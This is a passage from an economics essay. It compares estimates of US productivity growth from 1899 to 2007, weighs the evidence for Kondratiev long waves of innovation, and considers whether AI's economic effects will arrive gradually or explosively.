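Timing alone is weak evidence for Gordon's thesis, because the thesis is consistent with any lag from forty to ninety years. A better test is whether the growth came from the industries that made or used the great inventions, but Gordon did not calculate this.

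### Field's case for the 1930s

In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) put the peak of TFP growth in the Great Depression. Using annual data from a 1961 book by the economist John Kendrick, Field calculated that TFP in the private economy grew by 1.97 per cent a year in 1919–1929, 2.27 per cent in 1929–1941 and 1.51 per cent in 1941–1948.

Kendrick had found TFP growth of only 1.6 per cent in the 1930s, because he stopped at 1937. In a slump, firms keep buildings, machines and experienced staff that they cannot fully use. Output therefore falls by more than measured inputs, so TFP falls too, then rises again in the recovery. To find the long-run trend, economists compare years at similar points in the business cycle. Unemployment was 3.2 per cent in 1929 but 14.3 per cent in 1937. By 1941 it had fallen to 9.9 per cent, or about 6 per cent if people on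 government relief work count as employed.

By 1941 the United States was rearming, but it had spent only 2.5 per cent of what it would spend on the military from 1941 to 1945. Field therefore thought it was too early for lessons from war production to have raised productivity elsewhere.

Several industries outside manufacturing improved faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s:

| TFP growth, % a year | 1919–1929 | 1929–1941 | 1941–1948 |
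|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 1.60 | 2.01 | 0.53 |
| Electric utilities | 2.51 | 5.55 | 5.87 |
| Railroads | 1.63 | 2.91 | 2.56 |

The railroads achieved this while their capital stock shrank, as managers with little money to invest looked for better ways to use what they had. Manufacturers were also spending more on research. They employed 10,918 research scientists and engineers in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. The chemical company DuPont developed nylon and Teflon in these years.

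Field also claimed that the 1930s produced techniques that firms put to use only after the war. If so, some of the growth of the 1950s and 1960s originated in the Depression. This supports Field's case that the 1930s were technologically progressive, but it also means that TFP growth in any decade is a poor measure of how much people invented in it.

### Counting better workers and more industries

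Bakker and colleagues rebuilt the American productivity figures for 1899–1941. Kendrick had allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations, but not for rising education within each occupation. If clerks in 1940 had four more years of school than clerks in 1900 and produced more as a result, his method counted the extra output as TFP growth.

For their new estimates, Bakker and colleagues grouped workers by sex, age and education, and weighted each group by its average wage in the 1940 census. They found that the quality of labour improved by about 0.8 per cent a year, compared with Kendrick's estimate of 0.3 per cent. They also added construction, trade, finance, the post office and entertainment, which raised the share of the private economy with detailed estimates from 54 to 78 per cent.

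For 1929–1941 they also gave more weight to short-lived equipment, which has to earn more each year than a building of the same value. The changes reduce TFP growth but leave the growth of output per hour as it was:

| Contribution to growth in output per hour, 1929–1941, points a year | Kendrick's data | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Quality of labour | 0.16 | 0.46 |
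| TFP | 2.27 | 1.86 |

With inputs measured in much the same way as in official post-war statistics, the decades become easier to compare:

| Period | TFP growth in the private economy (% a year) | Total rise in TFP over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 1909–1919 | 0.64 | 7% |
| 1919–1929 | 1.63 | 18% |
| 1929–1941 | 1.86 | 25% |
| 1948–1960 | 1.98 | 27% |
| 1960–1973 | 2.21 | 33% |
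| 1973–1989 | 0.48 | 8% |
| 1989–2000 | 0.97 | 11% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.44 | 11% |

Gordon's wave still appears after these corrections. The 1930s, the decade Field emphasizes, remain the best period before the war but fall behind both post-war periods. The wave's shape changes a little, with growth building gradually from the 1920s to the 1960s and then dropping abruptly.

### How the choice of years moves the peak

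Gordon has changed his dating of the peak in productivity growth more than once. In his 1999 paper, TFP grew by 1.90 per cent a year in 1928–1950 and 2.35 per cent in 1950–1964 before any adjustments, and by 1.01 and 1.86 per cent after he adjusted the inputs. For one adjustment, he assumed that firms kept old trucks and buildings in service during the Depression instead of scrapping them at the usual age, so that capital grew faster than official figures implied. Field objected that worn-out equipment does less work, and Bakker and colleagues found no evidence to test the assumption. Applying it to their own figures would lower TFP growth in 1929–1941 by 0.18 percentage points.

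In the 2016 book, Gordon moved the peak to the 1940s. Field's (2017) *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential* reports the book's growth estimates as 1.8 per cent a year for the 1930s and 3.4 per cent for the 1940s. The dividing year is 1940, when unemployment was still 14.6 per cent. By 1950 it was 5.2 per cent, so part of the growth in the 1940s was recovery from the Depression.

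Field's research allows a rough estimate of how large that part was. In Kendrick's data, TFP was about 0.92 per cent higher for each percentage point fall in unemployment. The fall of 9.4 points between 1940 and 1950 would then have raised TFP by nearly 9 per cent, or almost 0.9 points a year, which is over half of the gap between Gordon's two decades.

Field used the same relationship to argue that even 1941 was too depressed a year to be a fair end point. Correcting for this raised estimated TFP growth outside farming from 2.31 to 2.78 per cent a year. Bakker and colleagues rejected the correction. Hourly earnings in manufacturing rose by 10.6 per cent in 1941, which suggests that employers were already short of workers. Counting relief workers as employed would also shrink the correction to 0.17 percentage points.

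Bakker and colleagues concluded that only a large cyclical correction could put the 1930s back in first place. But one of the other changes they list, using a newer official series for output, would add 0.23 points. Together with the smaller correction of 0.17, it would raise growth in 1929–1941 to about 2.26 per cent, slightly above the 2.21 per cent of 1960–1973. They had good reason to reject the newer series, because it can mislead when prices swing as much as they did in the 1930s. Still, growth differs less between the best decades than estimates differ between methods. The evidence for fast growth from about 1920 to 1973 is much stronger than the evidence for a peak in any particular decade.

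### How much came from the great inventions?

Bakker and colleagues made the calculation that Gordon had not. They multiplied each industry's TFP growth by its share of the economy. Electric utilities, for example, made up 2.2 per cent of the private economy in 1929–1941 and their TFP grew by 5.2 per cent a year, so they contributed 0.11 points. Adding up the industries that belong to Gordon's four groups gives these shares of total TFP growth:

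| Period | All great-invention industries | Without wholesale and retail trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 29% | 6% |
| 1909–1919 | 36% | 35% |
| 1919–1929 | 40% | 32% |
| 1929–1941 | 45% | 18% |
| 1899–1941 | 38% | 21% |

Much of the answer depends on why shops and wholesalers became more productive. Gordon treats supermarkets as a result of the combustion engine, because customers drove to them and lorries supplied them. But stores also became more productive by growing larger, and it is unclear how much of that gain was due to motor vehicles.

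Industries can also gain from inventions made elsewhere. Bakker and colleagues estimated these spillovers by testing whether productivity accelerated more in industries that added more electric motors or other equipment based on the great inventions per hour worked. Including the spillovers raises the great inventions' share of TFP growth to 50 per cent in the 1920s and 56 per cent in the 1930s. The estimates rest on only 19 manufacturing industries, and the relationship disappeared when the test for the 1930s covered the whole private economy. Electricity alone, including its spillovers, accounts for about 14 per cent of TFP growth in the 1920s.

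These shares could be too low as well as too high, because the method credits each gain to the industry where it appears. Farming, for example, counts as an "other" industry even though farmers were using tractors, pesticides and artificial fertiliser. It contributed 0.21 percentage points a year in the 1930s, about a ninth of the total.

Much of the growth nevertheless came from unglamorous industries such as railroads and food processing. Bakker and colleagues contrast this with the period from 1974 to 2012, when the production of information technology supplied 0.43 of the 0.79 percentage points of annual TFP growth outside farming, or 54 per cent. The great inventions supplied slightly more in absolute terms, 0.49 points a year, but a smaller share because the rest of the economy was improving too. The published version, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*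 (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), adds that the great inventions were less dominant than the leading technologies of the British Industrial Revolution.

The calculation ends in 1941, so it omits the decades when growth was fastest. Gordon's thesis could fit those decades better, because Americans built most of their suburbs and motorways then.

### Measuring breakthroughs without productivity data

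TFP can rise for reasons other than invention, so some economists have tried to count inventions directly. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of American patents since 1840. They reasoned that an important patent differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones:

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

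A patent with an average similarity of 0.3 to later patents and 0.1 to earlier ones would score 3, while a routine patent might score about 1. Words that were new at the time count for more than common ones. The method does not need citations, so it avoids the gap in citation data that Moser and Nicholas faced in their study of electricity.

The highest-scoring patents do cluster. Electricity and transport were prominent in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications from the 1980s. Part of the clustering may come from the method, since a new field brings vocabulary that everyone who later works in it has to use.

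The lag between invention and productivity growth seems to have varied. About forty years separate the inventions of the 1880s from the manufacturing boom of the 1920s, but the second cluster came only ten to thirty years before the fast growth of 1948–1973. If the second cluster mattered most, the delay in Gordon's wave would be much shorter than he supposed, and some of the decisive inventions would belong to the middle of the wave instead of its beginning. A review of Gordon's book in Books and Ideas allows for this by dating the development of his great inventions to 1890–1940.

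*Measuring our ignorance, one book at a time* (Alexopoulos and Cohen, 2009) uses the Library of Congress catalogue to count new American books on technology from 1909 to 1949. Publishers issue manuals when people are starting to use a technique, so books should date adoption better than patents do. The counts fell in the early 1930s and rose strongly after 1934. This supports Field's view of the later 1930s, but not of the whole decade. Three older lists of major innovations that Field cites also peak in the 1930s.

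### Schooling, war, roads and competition

The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 attending high school rose from about 11 per cent in 1900 to 68 per cent in 1938. Better labour accounted for about a quarter of the growth in output per hour between 1899 and 1941, and education accounted for nearly half of that quarter, or roughly an eighth of the growth. This direct contribution does not explain the rise in TFP, because Bakker and colleagues had already removed it from their TFP estimates. The timing does not fit either, because the quality of labour improved more slowly after 1919 than before. Educated workers may also have helped firms adopt new methods, but that effect is much harder to measure.

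Gordon attributes the productivity growth of the 1940s mainly to the war. Shipyards and aircraft factories learned to produce far more per hour of work, and he argued that manufacturers kept these skills afterwards. Field replied that TFP in manufacturing, where the lessons should have been most useful, fell between 1941 and 1948. Car makers built no passenger cars from February 1942 until October 1945, so they gained no experience of making them, and most wartime production lines closed when the war ended. Crafts also found the claim of a wartime leap unpersuasive. Field's comparison could miss benefits that arrived after 1948, but Gordon would need evidence of them.

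Recovery from the Depression is a good explanation for the rapid growth of 1933–1937, when firms put idle capacity back to work, but a poor one for 1929–1941 as a whole. Recovery may explain more of the growth after the war, because the war had delayed some products that were ready to sell. For instance, commercial television began in 1939, but the government banned manufacturers from making sets from 1942 to 1945.

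Public road building fits the wave better. The stock of streets and highways grew by 4.3 per cent a year in 1929–1941 and 4.2 per cent in 1948–1973, but by only 1.6 per cent a year from then until 2000. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a fast-growing country needs more roads and can afford to build them. Roads are also part of Gordon's own account, because they made cars and lorries far more useful.

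Other New Deal policies could have held productivity back. A 1933 law let firms limit competition, which protects inefficient producers. Bakker and colleagues think it did little lasting harm, because the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935 and the government later returned to promoting competition.

They put more weight on competition and research, partly because European firms had access to many of the same inventions and gained less from them. British TFP grew by about 0.7 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937. Output per hour in German manufacturing fell from 60 per cent of the American level in 1909 to 45 per cent in 1936, when inefficient use of labour and equipment accounted for slightly more than half of the gap. British and German cartels protected weak firms, whereas American companies were quicker to scrap old machinery. American industry also spent ten times as much on research as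 British industry in 1930, though the American economy was only about four times as large. The great inventions may have been necessary for the American surge, but they did not produce an equally large one everywhere that firms could use them.

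## Do major innovations arrive in long waves?

Some economists regard the American surge of 1920–1970 as one of a series of long waves, also called Kondratiev waves after Nikolai Kondratiev, the Russian economist who described them in the 1920s. These economists think growth has sped up and slowed down in cycles of about fifty years since the late eighteenth century because major innovations come in bunches.

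Kondratiev studied prices, interest rates, foreign trade and the output of coal and iron, mainly in England, France and the United States. He fitted a curve to each series to represent long-run growth, then averaged the deviations from that curve over several years to bring out slow swings. In *Business Cycles* (1939), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter dated the waves slightly differently and linked them to particular innovations. The dates below are Kondratiev's, as listed in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010).

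| Upswing | Downswing | Innovations that Schumpeter linked to the wave |
|---|---|---|
| About 1790 to 1810–17 | 1810–17 to 1844–51 | Cotton textiles, iron, steam power |
| 1844–51 to 1870–75 | 1870–75 to 1890–96 | Railways |
| 1890–96 to 1914–20 | From 1914–20 | Electricity, cars |

Kondratiev had no firm rule for choosing his growth curves, and the choice of curve changes the swings around it. Repeated averaging can also produce smooth cycles of almost any length, as Silverberg (2003) notes in the survey *Long Waves*.

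### Why would innovations bunch?

Schumpeter argued that few people can push a new idea past every obstacle, but many can copy one that has worked. A pioneer's success therefore attracts a swarm of imitators, who borrow and invest. In time they upset prices and costs so much that nobody can plan sensibly, and innovation slackens until the economy has adjusted. In his account, small innovations cause short cycles, and the largest, such as railways, cause waves of about fifty years.

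In his review *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, the American economist Simon Kuznets (1940) found two large gaps in this argument. He asked why a pioneer should wait for the imitators to finish instead of moving on to another industry. Talent can always be scarce without being scarcer in some decades than in others. If pioneers kept working and each drew the same number of imitators, innovations would arrive in a steady stream. Kuznets thought that only the very largest of the underlying inventions might plausibly come in bunches, and even their timing might depend on the economy. Electricity, for example, may have had to wait until engineers had exhausted the possibilities of steam.

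Kuznets also objected that nobody had shown the waves in output. Kondratiev's evidence came largely from prices, interest rates and values at current prices, which peaked around the Napoleonic Wars, the years after the American Civil War and the First World War. When Schumpeter used quantities, he judged them by looking at charts. He thought that pig iron consumption showed his cycles "very well", but Kuznets saw no long wave in the British or German figures. In the American figures, Kuznets saw two long waves in a period when Schumpeter's dates allowed only one.

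In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch proposed a reason why major innovations bunch together. While existing products are profitable, firms improve them and avoid risky alternatives. Once markets are full and profits have fallen, firms have less to lose from trying something radical. Mensch therefore expected "basic" innovations, the ones that start new industries, to cluster in depressions, and his list of them seemed to show such clusters in the 1880s and 1930s.

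Carlota Perez, a scholar of technology and development, put more weight on finance and institutions. In her 2002 book, each technological revolution starts with an installation phase, when financiers invest heavily in new industries and infrastructure. This phase usually ends in a bubble and a crash. If governments and firms then adapt their rules and habits, a deployment phase follows, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. Perez dates the revolutions from 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971. The gaps between them range from 33 to 63 years, so her account does not depend on a regular cycle.

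Long-wave theories usually claim that major innovations cluster at certain times, that the clusters recur at a fixed interval, and that they drive growth. Each claim could be true without the others.

### Do basic innovations cluster?

To test for clusters, researchers need a list of basic innovations, each with the year of its first successful commercial use. Choosing the innovations and dating them both involve judgement. For instance, one compiler dates the steamship from its first commercial success and another from its first Atlantic crossing.

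John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete criticised Mensch's list in 1981. Mensch had taken his cases from *The Sources of Invention*, a 1958 book whose authors had not tried to assemble a representative sample and were more interested in invention than in commercial use. Clark, Freeman and Soete also disputed how he had selected and dated cases. They found much weaker clustering, mostly near the start of upswings rather than in depressions, and argued that the spread of an innovation mattered more than its first appearance.

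In *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, Kleinknecht (1987) accepted much of this criticism but defended the idea that innovations come in waves. He applied the critics' twentieth-century corrections to Mensch's list, then merged it with two others, one by Jacob van Duijn and one by Haustein and Neuwirth. An innovation on all three lists counted three times, because all the compilers had judged it important. However, the later compilers knew Mensch's list, so their judgments were not fully independent.

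Kleinknecht took periods of fast and slow economic growth from an earlier study, moved them back by about twelve years, and compared the rate of innovation in each. The merged list rose and fell as he expected. So did Haustein and Neuwirth's list on its own, except that the last fall was too small to be significant:

| Period | Expected rate | Basic innovations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | Low | 0.86 |
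| 1881–1901 | High | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | Low | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | High | 1.44 |
| 1962–1972 | Low | 1.27 |

Silverberg objected that Kleinknecht's test assumed a normal distribution, which is unsuitable for small counts. This matters less than it sounds, because the first two rows represent 18 and 37 innovations over equal numbers of years, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in fifty if the true rate had been constant. Silverberg's more serious objection is that any random series has stretches above and below its average, and a researcher who can choose the lag between innovation and growth has some freedom to line the periods up with these stretches. Kleinknecht did get similar results with lags of ten and fifteen years. He found no waves before about 1850, only a steady rise.

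Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, avoided choosing periods. They combined van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, which gave them between zero and eight innovations a year from 1764 to 1976. They counted each innovation once and used the earliest date. Counting an innovation three times would have spoiled their test by making it look like a cluster.

As in the study of English patents, the benchmark was a Poisson process, in which innovations arrive independently. Silverberg and Verspagen compared Poisson models with negative binomial models, which allow extra bunching, and tried trends of different shapes. A negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted best, and the Poisson model still fitted less well when given more flexible trends. Basic innovations therefore seem to cluster somewhat more than they would by chance.

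This is a modest result. Some of the clustering may come from compilers who listed parts of one breakthrough separately, as they could easily do with electric power. Schumpeter expected related innovations to follow a major one but, as Silverberg points out, never claimed that unrelated breakthroughs cluster.

### Do the clusters recur every fifty years?

Silverberg and Verspagen also tested whether the clusters came at regular intervals, and whether many innovations in one year made further innovations more likely in the next. Neither test found a pattern. The working-paper version, *Breaking the Waves* (2000), concludes that economists who attributed long waves to clusters of basic innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

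In *Cycles in basic innovations*, de Groot and Franses (2005) reached a different conclusion from the same data. They tried every cycle length from 1 to 66 years and kept the five that fitted best, which were 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The 13-year and 34-year cycles were not individually significant. The others need a correction, because testing 66 lengths will probably produce a few good fits by luck. A strict correction multiplies each p-value by 66. This raises the p-value for the 5-year cycle from 0.008 to 0.54 and for the 24-year cycle from 0.005 to 0.30, so neither is convincing.

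The 61-year cycle remains statistically significant, as its p-value rises only from 0.0001 to 0.007. But the model uses a simple exponential trend and doesn't allow for random clustering, although Silverberg and Verspagen had found that the data needed both a curved trend and an allowance for clustering. A bend in the trend can easily be mistaken for part of a very long cycle, especially when the record covers only three and a half cycles. The timing also fits Mensch's theory only in part. The theory requires innovations to be most plentiful at the low points of Kondratiev's waves, which was true from the 1880s, but before about 1850 innovations were scarce at those points.

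The best evidence for recurrence may be the text-based ranking of American patents by Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, which shows clusters in the 1880s, the 1920s and 1930s, and from the 1980s. Kleinknecht had forecast in 1987 that radical innovation would revive in the 1980s and 1990s. The clusters are roughly 45 and 55 years apart. If clusters arrived at random, the chance that two successive gaps would be at least this similar is their difference divided by their sum, or 10/100, so the spacing is some evidence of a cycle but far from proof.

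### Is there a long wave in output?

Solomos Solomou, an economic historian at Cambridge, found no fifty-year cycle in national output. According to de Groot and Franses, his 1998 book reports cycles of about 9 and 25 years in British GDP, 5, 11 and 19 years in American GDP, and 11 and 24 years in German GDP. These cycles varied between eras and were not synchronized across countries. In 1992, Rainer Metz reported long waves in the output of eight European countries, but he later withdrew the finding.

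Korotayev and Tsirel make the main statistical case for long waves, using spectral analysis of world GDP growth from 1871 to 2007. Spectral analysis treats a series as a sum of regular waves and measures how much of the variation each wavelength accounts for. They found a cycle of 52 to 53 years, but in the original data it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation and was not statistically significant.

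They blamed the violent swings of the world wars and the Depression, and replaced the growth rate for each year from 1914 to 1946 with a constant. The probability that the cycle was due to chance then fell to 6 or 7 per cent. It fell to between 4 and 5 per cent when they treated a 17-year cycle as part of the same wave, on the grounds that three such cycles last about 52 years.

The result is weak because it only just passes the usual 5 per cent test after two such choices. The replaced years make up almost a quarter of the record. Smoothing out the wars is reasonable, but the Depression is one of the main events that a theory of long waves should explain.

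No method can make up for the shortness of the record. The 137 years hold only 2.6 cycles of 52 years, and even two centuries would hold only about four. The record would also fit two cycles of 68 years or three of 46, so the data can hardly distinguish a 52-year wave from one of either length. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves*, a study of prices and world GDP, acknowledges the common objection that there are too few observations for a rigorous test.

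*When is a Wave a Wave?* (Silverberg 2005) explains why researchers might keep finding a fifty-year cycle that does not exist. In many economic series, slower swings are larger than faster ones, and no particular length stands out. The strongest apparent cycle in such a series tends to last about half as long as the record. Economists with 100 to 150 years of data should therefore expect to see cycles of 50 to 75 years. If Silverberg is right, the apparent cycle will lengthen as data accumulate, whereas a true Kondratiev wave would stay the same length.

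Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, still find long waves in world GDP growth, but report that developing countries now generate them, whereas the richest countries mainly did before. This fits poorly with an explanation based on new inventions. Developing countries can grow quickly by adopting technology that is already old elsewhere, so their growth may have little to do with the latest cluster of inventions.

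### Do clusters drive growth?

Schumpeter's first wave shows why it is difficult to link clusters of innovations to growth. It began in 1787 with cotton, iron and steam, yet steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830 and contributed most between 1850 and 1870, during what Schumpeter called the railway wave.

Any effect on growth may also come late. In 1993 Silverberg and Doris Lehnert simulated an economy with a model that assumes innovation drives growth. Innovation was practically uncorrelated with productivity growth in the same years, but it was a good predictor of productivity growth 20 to 30 years later. The simulation cannot show that real innovations raise growth, but it suggests that the delay could be much longer than Kleinknecht's twelve years. In a fifty-year wave, a delay that long would move the main effect from the middle of an upswing to its end.

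Kuznets's doubt about bunching also applies to the spread of innovations. If some take ten years to spread and others sixty, a cluster's effects will be scattered over decades. Transport and energy networks may be an exception. Silverberg describes studies in which these networks often took about fifty years to spread and followed one another about fifty years apart, while other technologies spread faster and less regularly. Investment in networks is large enough to affect a whole economy, so their spread is the most promising mechanism for a long wave, although nobody has explained why the interval should be fifty years.

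Slow swings in growth can occur without waves of innovation. In Silverberg and Lehnert's model, innovations arrived independently at a constant average rate and spread gradually as firms bought new equipment. Output still fluctuated strongly over periods of 40 to 60 years, without a regular cycle. When they dated the swings in output and compared them with the number of innovations, depressions appeared to trigger innovation, even though in the model innovation affected output and output did not affect innovation. A correlation like the one Mensch reported is therefore poor evidence that depressions cause innovation.

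Some supporters of long waves no longer rely on output figures. An article on BBVA OpenMind by Freeman's co-author on *As Time Goes By* (2001) argues that such totals "conceal as much as they reveal", and that the important events are successive transformations of the economy's structure. This reading makes Perez's phases more useful, as a description of how finance, infrastructure and institutions changed together. But without predictions about output or the timing of innovations, it is hard to say what evidence would count against them.

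## Would AI's economic effects be gradual too?

Economic historians have good evidence on how fast economies changed once a new technology worked, but that evidence is little help in predicting how fast AI itself will improve. AI systems could become far more capable in a year or two while national output takes decades to respond, as it did after Watt improved the steam engine.

AI's ability in research mathematics jumped in this way in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released new results from an internal model, including computer-checked versions of many proofs. Retraction Watch counted 722 manuscripts, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). New theorems seldom raise economic output quickly, so this ability can jump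 without a visible change in GDP.

A historical lag is also hard to apply to AI because the predicted date depends on the starting point. A forty-year delay like electricity's would put the gains in about 2052 counting from the image-recognition program that revived neural networks in 2012, or in 2062 counting from the release of ChatGPT. And a handful of earlier technologies is too few to establish a typical lag. It is more useful to ask whether the causes of the earlier delays are present now.

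### Do the old causes of delay apply to AI?

The gradualist case starts from a pattern in Crafts's *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021). Steam, electricity and information technology all had large effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was long for steam and electricity. *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, the University of Sussex's summary of the paper, attributes the lag to step-by-step improvement in the technology, a slow fall in the price of equipment of a given quality, and the time firms needed to reorganise.

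Of these reasons, price applies least to AI. Steam power became cheaper slowly, whereas the price of computing has fallen almost without pause. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), compare a $349 graphics processor from 2007, which did 0.3 trillion calculations a second, with a $299 one from 2024, which did 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computing fell by 98 per cent in those seventeen years. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months until 2024.

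But a cheap technology can still be immature. If a system does most of a job well but fails unpredictably on the rest, somebody has to check its work, and the checking can use up much of the saving. Early electric motors, which were cheap but hard to control, had a comparable weakness.

Sunk capital should delay AI less than it delayed electric motors. Salter's rule favours keeping equipment that is already paid for, but most of the cost of office work is future wages, and AI runs on computers the firm already owns. Replacement can therefore pay as soon as AI does the same work for less than the wage. The rule implies slower adoption in factories, warehouses and lorries, where using AI may mean scrapping machinery that still works. AI also needs new data centres and power stations, and Baily and colleagues warn that investors have done serious damage in the past by overestimating demand for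 such long-lived assets.

The need to reorganise looks like a better reason to expect delay. Baily and colleagues cite Timothy Bresnahan's finding that firms mostly adopted earlier forms of AI where they had to change little else, for example in companies that had been digital from the start. A hospital or an insurer has to decide who may act on an AI system's advice and who is responsible when it is wrong. But new firms can replace old ones that fail to adapt. Most of the productivity growth in French cotton spinning after 1806 came about this way, and a new firm built around AI doesn't have to build a mill. This could happen quickly in software or advertising, though it will be slower wherever a newcomer needs a licence, a hospital or a railway line.

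Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) centre their argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on missing complements. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology's capabilities will. Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. If, for example, discovery took four years and trials took eight, instant discovery would shorten the process by only a third.

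Two of these researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made the point more strongly in 2025. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI's spread lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes endanger people. In the later essay, Kapoor and colleagues treat such delays as something people can change, and ask whether computer simulation or different rules could speed up drug testing. The length of a trial is partly a policy choice, so history doesn't determine how long future trials will take. Delays in medicine also don't imply similar delays in software, where a new version can reach users the day it is released.

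### Inventions in the method of invention

Crafts thought AI could be the basis of another industrial revolution, rather than simply repeat the history of steam, because it may make research itself more productive. In his view, the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which did little for productivity at first but raised the rate of technological progress in the long run.

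An invention in the method of invention is one that lowers the cost of research and development. The microscope is an example, because it made many later discoveries easier. Such an invention can raise growth for longer than an ordinary one. Suppose technology raises output by 1 per cent a year. A better lamp that raises output by 5 per cent and takes ten years to spread adds about half a percentage point a year to growth over that decade, and nothing afterwards. A tool that makes all research 50 per cent more productive raises growth from 1 to 1.5 per cent a year for as long as the advantage lasts. After forty years, output is 5 per cent higher with the lamp and 22 per cent higher with the research tool than it would have been with neither.

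But the advantage may not last. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, a one-time rise in research productivity speeds up growth only temporarily, unless the tool keeps improving.

Baily and colleagues look for signs that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, belongs in this category. They sort the possible gains into observation, analysis, communication and organisation. Generative AI can fill in missing parts of an astronomical image, measure attitudes in large bodies of text, draft grant applications and help build "digital twins", computer models that stand in for a patient or a production line during testing. They conclude that the technology has the potential to be both a general purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. They expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, but are very uncertain about its size and timing.

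Their evidence that researchers use AI is clearer than their evidence that research has become more productive. Scientists account for a much larger share of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than of employment. On calls with investors in 2023, only about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research. AI-related patents rose by about half, but this happened by 2019, several years before ChatGPT, and the patents mostly record research on AI rather than research done with it.

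Baily and colleagues also list reasons for caution. The transistor and the basic designs of computers existed by the end of the 1940s, but productivity did not surge until about fifty years later. It is unclear whether a model trained mostly on text can discover new scientific laws. The effects of earlier digital technology may also be fading, in which case generative AI would have to contribute a good deal just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate.

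### The case for a break with the past

Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle and some skills, but people still had to run the factories and do the research. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that general purpose technologies have usually transformed economies gradually, but argues that AI could be an exception if it replaces human labour in most kinds of work. The closest parallels would then be the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Even the Industrial Revolution took about a century to raise British growth, so the argument for a faster change has to rest on economic models instead of precedent.

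The basic model concerns what happens when labour can be manufactured. In an ordinary economy, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by much less than double. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can double the "workers" as well, and output doubles too. The stock of machines, including AI, then grows at the rate

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

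Suppose that each year a country invests 20 per cent of its output, its capital yields a third of its value in output, and 5 per cent of that capital wears out. Growth is 0.2 × 0.333 − 0.05, or 1.7 per cent a year. If better technology doubles the output from each unit of capital, growth rises to 8.3 per cent, and a second doubling raises it to 21.7 per cent. Steady technical progress therefore makes growth accelerate in this economy, rather than giving steady growth as it would in an ordinary one. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived this result in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019).

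Research could provide a second feedback loop. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, was plausible this century. For much of history, larger populations produced more ideas, which allowed the economy to feed more people. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers to produce ideas.

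Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of AI's efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do, and that the first doubling takes two years. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 times as long as the first, or a year and a half. Later doublings keep getting shorter, and all of them, including the first, take no more than eight years in total. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes three years, the third takes four and a half, and progress slows. Nobody knows which case applies. Even in the first case, AI could not in practice keep doubling its efficiency endlessly within eight years, because experiments need computers and time however clever the researcher is.

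In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

The most serious objection is already in the paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones. If production needs many tasks and people cannot easily substitute one for another, the tasks that resist improvement hold back the total. In the simplest case, where every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output per unit of input is multiplied by

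1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Here s is the share of the work, measured by cost, that AI takes over, and k is the factor by which AI cuts the cost of that share.

| Share of work AI takes over | Gain if AI does it 10 times as cheaply | Gain if AI does it for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

While people still do half of the work, even free AI can only double output. This limit disappears as AI's share of the work approaches 100 per cent, as models of explosive growth assume. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will take over nearly everything, including physical work, and how long the last tenth will take. The table understates the gains where buyers can switch to products that need less human work. It also leaves out the cost of changing over, so the gains would arrive more slowly than it implies.

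### How much research can AI do now?

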